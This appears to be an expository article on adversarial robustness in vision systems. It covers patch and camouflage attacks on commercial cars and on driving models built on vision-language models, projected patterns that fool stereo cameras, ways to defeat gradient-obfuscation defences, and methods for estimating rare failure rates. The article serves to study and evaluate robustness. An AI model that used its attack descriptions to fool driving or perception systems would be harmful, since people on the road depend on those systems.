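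This resembles the results on commercial cars. Success against 11 open models did not carry over to the deployed system in any simple way, perhaps because Flock's cameras, according to Carscoops, also use cues such as wheels and heat. Covering the windows removes real evidence that the object is a car, so the pattern itself may have contributed little to the final result. A plain wrap over the same surfaces would have been a useful control. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries more broadly that products of this kind are mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust them without serious testing.

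Using several cues may protect other systems too. RAND, a US policy research organisation, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American defence applications than academic work implies. According to its report, these attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target, there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide things, and combining data from different sensors reduces the risk further.

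### Driving systems built on vision-language models

A traditional driving system has separate parts for perceiving the scene, predicting what others will do and planning a route. Some newer designs give much of this work to a vision-language model. If one model both perceives a sign and chooses the action, there may be no separate sign memory to correct its errors, so the model's errors could more often cause the whole system to fail.

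Current evidence on this comes from research systems. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares open-source designs in CARLA, a driving simulator. The tests are closed-loop, meaning each action by the simulated car changes what its camera sees next, so they can measure whether a patch leads to unsafe driving, not just whether it changes one output. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a patch made for one design also works on others.

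*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a single camouflage method caused wrong driving commands across several models and scenarios. The results on C1 to C4 suggest that this may not carry over to a commercial car, since transfer between research models had looked strong in that case too.

### Finding causes from outside a closed system

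A test on a real car includes the parts that a laboratory test leaves out, such as the camera, the memory and the rules for displaying a sign, so it can show whether an attack would affect a driver. But the dashboard shows only the final result. When an attack on C3 failed, the network may have recognised the sign throughout, or it may have missed the sign in nearly every frame and detected it once. A failed attempt to hide a sign from a car with a memory is therefore poor evidence that the car's network is robust.

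A successful attack can also leave the cause of the failure unknown. Wang and colleagues do not know why C2 was more vulnerable than most research models. They suggest that the manufacturer may have made the detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, or that the car may use an older network because new designs take years to reach production. They also suggest that the manufacturer tuned stop signs and speed limits separately, which could explain why only one function failed. The six successful runs are consistent with all three explanations, and each would call for a different repair.

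Researchers can still learn a lot about a closed system by carefully varying its inputs. Wang and colleagues discovered the memory without access to the software, using ordinary signs. They varied only the time since the sign had disappeared and watched when the display responded. The same approach could test the false-alarm explanation. For example, researchers could show C2 and the other cars faded or partly covered stop signs and compare how often each car misses them.

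Researchers can investigate the cause of a failure further when the algorithms are open. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study of stereo vision, in which a system estimates distance by matching the images from two cameras. Stripes and other repeated patterns can cause the system to match the images incorrectly and misjudge the distance. In one test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem close enough to trigger automatic braking.

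The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models. This suggests that the matching problem causes it, rather than a peculiarity of one trained network. They changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match, and they also modified the AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that an ordinary striped fence can cause the error without an attacker.

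## How adversarial failures compare with errors on ordinary inputs

The tests with projected patterns cannot be used to estimate how often striped fences make a stereo camera misjudge distances in ordinary driving. An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that cause errors, but a failure rate has to be measured on the inputs that arrive in normal use.

### Searching and sampling

To estimate a failure rate, a tester draws inputs at random from normal use and counts the errors. Suppose a classifier gets 3,000 independent inputs right. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of a run without errors would be

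(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of classifying 3,000 inputs without an error. A higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so a tester who sees no errors in 3,000 inputs can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For n inputs with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n. This bound holds only if the inputs are independent and resemble those in normal use. Three thousand consecutive video frames of one stop sign would establish much less, because they are nearly the same picture.

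An attack on the same 3,000 images might succeed on every one. The two results don't conflict, because they measure different things:

failure rate:  P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

share of images open to attack:  P[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Robust accuracy is the percentage of images with no errors anywhere within the perturbation limit. An image counts as open to attack whether errors fill half of that region or a trillionth of it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an extreme case from earlier work on an artificial dataset, where an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below one in 100 million.

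### Errors in random noise

The two measurements are related when the sampled inputs are noisy images, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise of scale σ, so that each value changes by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

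d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If random noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1, causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of about 0.23. The noise is much longer. Its typical length is σ√n, which is about 5.5 for an image with 3,072 values and about 39 for one with 150,528. In the larger image, an attacker can therefore succeed with a change about 170 times shorter than the typical noise. Spread evenly over the image, that change would be about 0.15 units per value on the 0–255 scale.

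The formula assumes that the boundary is flat and that the noise is Gaussian and does not change the correct class. For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality still bounds the distance to the nearest error, but for the noisy images rather than the clean one. If the error rate in noise, μ, is below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No other boundary shape with the same error rate keeps the typical noisy image farther from an error than a flat one does.

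A clean image can be far from any error even when many of its noisy copies are close to one. Suppose a classifier is wrong everywhere outside a sphere that is centred on the clean image and contains 99% of its noisy copies, and right everywhere inside it. With 3,072 values per image and σ = 0.1, the clean image would be about 5.7 from the nearest error, but half of the noisy copies would be within 0.16 of one.

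Real networks are usually much closer to the flat case. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise scale at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to what the flat case predicts. An adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than expected.

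The prediction can also be inaccurate for individual images. A network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, a rate that predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246. An attack found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024.

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to the original inputs as one would expect from the classifier's error rate on inputs with random noise added. This explains their distance but not which patterns, such as non-robust features, the network responds to.

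The formula also shows why an adversarial example is a poor guide to how often a classifier makes errors. The table keeps the distance to the nearest error at 0.23 and changes only the amount of noise.

| Noise scale σ | Error rate with a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.05 | About 1 in 600,000 |
| 0.02 | Practically zero |

Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how noisy the camera is. Even then, the estimate would cover only Gaussian noise, while real images also vary in lighting, viewpoint and content.

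Removing nearby errors is correspondingly hard. Keeping a flat boundary at least 0.5 away from an image would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million in noise of scale 0.1. Current networks have far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of scale 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

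### Where the two kinds of error occur

Ordinary errors and adversarial errors also tend to occur in different places. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared them on an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. They trained networks in a way that approximated unlimited data. The remaining test errors were mostly close to the true boundary, on images people would also find difficult. Adversarial examples turned up almost everywhere, and the networks' mistakes on them were often obvious.

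Restricting the attack to the data manifold, the set of images that the task can produce, eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. Those that remained resembled ordinary test errors on difficult images. So most of the errors in the unrestricted attack were on images that would never occur in the task. This experiment is harder to run on photographs because nobody knows exactly which images a camera can produce.

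Some theorems suggest that nearby errors are unavoidable when inputs have many dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises one by Shafahi and colleagues. It covers any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the space of possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

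1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the space, and it equals 1 if they are spread evenly. At ε = 1, the bound is 99.3% when U is 1, but it falls to zero when U reaches about 145. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, so their U is probably enormous and the theorem may not give a useful bound for them.

### What a failed attack establishes

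An attack can fail because a defence has made errors harder to find without removing them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker.

Some defences make it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient. One kind cleans each image before classifying it, using a step such as rounding that has no useful gradient. Because cleaning barely changes the image, the attacker can run the defence as usual but compute the gradient as though the cleaning step left the image unchanged. Another kind alters each image at random. The attacker can then average the gradient over many random alterations, as in the attack that produced the 3D-printed turtle. With such methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy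 to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other, while staying within the limits that the defenders had set.

They also list warning signs of a useless gradient, such as a one-step attack working better than an iterative one, or random search finding errors that the gradient attack missed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, because the signs do not cover every case.

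Random noise can also help show whether a defence works. Ford and colleagues tested several of the broken defences in Gaussian noise and found that they did not improve accuracy, so this test would have exposed the problem without a clever attack. But the test can wrongly suggest that a defence has failed. A handwritten-digit network by Mądry and colleagues resisted small adversarial perturbations better, although its accuracy in noise had not improved.

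An attack on a commercial car can fail because of components outside the network, such as the spatial memory that stores a sign after one detection.

### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every network with AutoAttack to avoid such overestimates. It also invites attacks designed for particular defences, because developers might tune a defence to AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 robust models on the leaderboard in July 2026. The table gives the most robust model in each category and, for comparison, the best accuracy of any ordinary model on the same dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

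| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 75.28% is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better unlisted models may exist.

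Adversarial training reduces the errors that an attacker can find, but the resulting robust models make more mistakes on unaltered images. The 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs come from attackers. On average, the robust ImageNet models have 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. Suppose an ordinary model has 81.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. A robust model with the average accuracies makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for a particular defence, where the threshold is 7.1%.

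### Realistic attackers

Gilmer and colleagues question whether small perturbations matter for security. They found no compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to evade software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering an existing one.

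An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

An attacker could submit ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against adversarial examples increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, so this attack succeeds more often against them.

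They also tested the digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence for MNIST, against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. When they changed background pixels freely and left the digit alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors. This attack needed a median of six tries and did not use the network's parameters or training data.

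Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered version of each image, out of a vast number of possible changes, yet that version is very likely to fool an undefended model. Goodfellow also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that can reveal shortcomings of deep networks. This defence fits the use of adversarial examples as probes, which does not require a plausible attacker.

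### Robustness to one change and to others

A probe's result applies to the changes it allows, and a network that resists those may be weaker against others. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small perturbations on a standard set of image corruptions. It did better overall than an ordinary network, but its accuracy under the most severe change in contrast was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Similarly, training an ImageNet network on noisy images raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy in simulated fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

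JPEG compression reduced the same ImageNet network's accuracy on images with heavy noise from 57% to 10%. The compression made changes that people can hardly see, and nobody had optimised them to fool the network.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not reliably predict robustness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked the images given to two question-answering vision-language models. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered images but lost less accuracy under attack.

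A network can also be too insensitive to change. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered images until the object disappeared into coloured noise, while keeping the network's original answer. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave the original class for every image, with almost complete confidence, while a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the images. Adversarial training did not reduce this attack's success. Evidence about people is limited because only five took part in the pilot study.

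Networks that resist small perturbations can still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each caused two of four robust ImageNet classifiers to disagree. One classifier might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes. On the pictures that involved it, each classifier matched individual participants' choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

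The low scores partly result from the test's design. Whichever class a person chooses, exactly one of the two classifiers agrees, so the four classifiers' scores must average 50%. A better comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This gap is evidence of a real difference, but it could be smaller on ordinary photographs because the researchers made these pictures to provoke disagreement.

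### Finding failures in real and controlled images

Other methods look for systematic failures without perturbing anything. Barlow, which Singla, Nushi and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, divides real images into groups and computes two numbers for each group C:

error rate = errors in C / images in C

error coverage = errors in C / all errors.

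A useful group of inputs has an unusually high error rate and also accounts for many of the classifier's errors. Barlow forms the groups using visual features from an adversarially trained network, because people can interpret pictures of these features more easily. It then fits a small decision tree that uses the features to predict where the classifier will fail.

An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of purse images. The error rate was 41.79% among images where a feature resembling a buckle was weak, and this group contained 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply that the group made up about 47% of the purse images and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%. For monasteries, a feature resembling greenery identified a group with an error rate 24.84 percentage points above the average. An attack does not produce error rates for groups of ordinary images like these.

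The result is still a correlation, so purses without buckles could be harder for some other reason. The images also came from the training set, so the rates on new photographs may differ. The training set has about 1,300 images per class, compared with 50 in the validation set.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) works on a similar principle but also describes each group in words. It groups images that have similar errors and similar vectors in a model like CLIP, then looks for a phrase whose vector matches each group. The researchers tested it on 1,235 cases they had built with a known weak group. In some cases, the group was rare in the training data. In others, it had many wrong labels, or the class usually appeared together with something else. Domino identified only 36% of the weak groups, even though all of them were present in the data, but this was 12 percentage points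 more than earlier methods. It gave the group's exact name in 35% of cases.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Nobody altered the photographs, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the collection's makers ran a ResNet-50 on photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, discarded those it classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence, and ended up with 7,500 images in 200 classes. ResNet-50 scores zero on the collection by design, so that score cannot serve as a failure rate. Networks with other architectures also do badly on these images, which is more informative because it suggests that the networks share weaknesses on real photographs.

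Researchers can also construct images to test a particular explanation. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) describe pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and ranked "indri" second. People mostly judge such pictures by shape. The same architecture learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on a version of ImageNet with altered styles.

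The researchers choose which clues conflict in this test, so they can attribute the error to texture more confidently than they could after an open-ended attack. But cats with elephant skin do not occur in normal use, so this result does not show how often the classifier fails there either. Barlow and Domino can come closer to measuring that rate if their images are a fair sample of those the classifier will see.

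### Rare failures that samples miss

The main argument for searching for failures is that random samples miss rare ones. If a classifier fails once in 100,000 inputs, a tester who draws 3,000 has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) models the number of draws needed to find the first failure as a geometric distribution, whose average is one divided by the failure rate, or 100,000 here. A classifier that makes no errors on 3,000 test inputs could still have a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 errors a day if it processes a million images a day.

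Parulekar and Liu (2026) make the same argument about language models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which studies outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Random sampling is an impractical way to find such rare outputs, but large-scale use can still make them almost certain to occur eventually. A search may find an example quickly, and engineers can then study and repair the failure.

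A search can also help estimate a failure rate if the researcher tracks how rare the searched inputs are. Suppose a car's detector fails only on foggy-night drives, which make up one drive in 1,000, and fails on one in 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate is one in a million drives. A tester who samples only foggy-night drives will see a failure about once in 1,000 drives, and can multiply that rate by the known frequency of such drives to recover the overall rate.

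Multilevel splitting applies this idea without knowing the dangerous condition in advance. It starts with random inputs, keeps those that come closest to failure, generates new inputs near them, and repeats. If a tenth of the inputs pass each of five stages, the estimated failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵.

According to *SCARCE* (2026), a method of this type needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a rate near 10⁻⁵, while plain random sampling needs 10 million. The new inputs at each stage must follow the same distribution as inputs in normal use. Parulekar and Liu run their version on a language model's internal activations and have to approximate that distribution, so a poor approximation can bias their estimates.

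Such estimates can also be wrong when the search misses some kinds of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a method that makes a language model's failures more common, then estimates their original rate. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures of most types. But some of the method's estimates were far too low when the amplified failures included few of those that occur naturally. Others were far too high because they relied on one rare failure that happened to turn up.

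An ordinary adversarial attack does not record how likely a camera is to produce the altered image, so researchers cannot correct its results for that likelihood.
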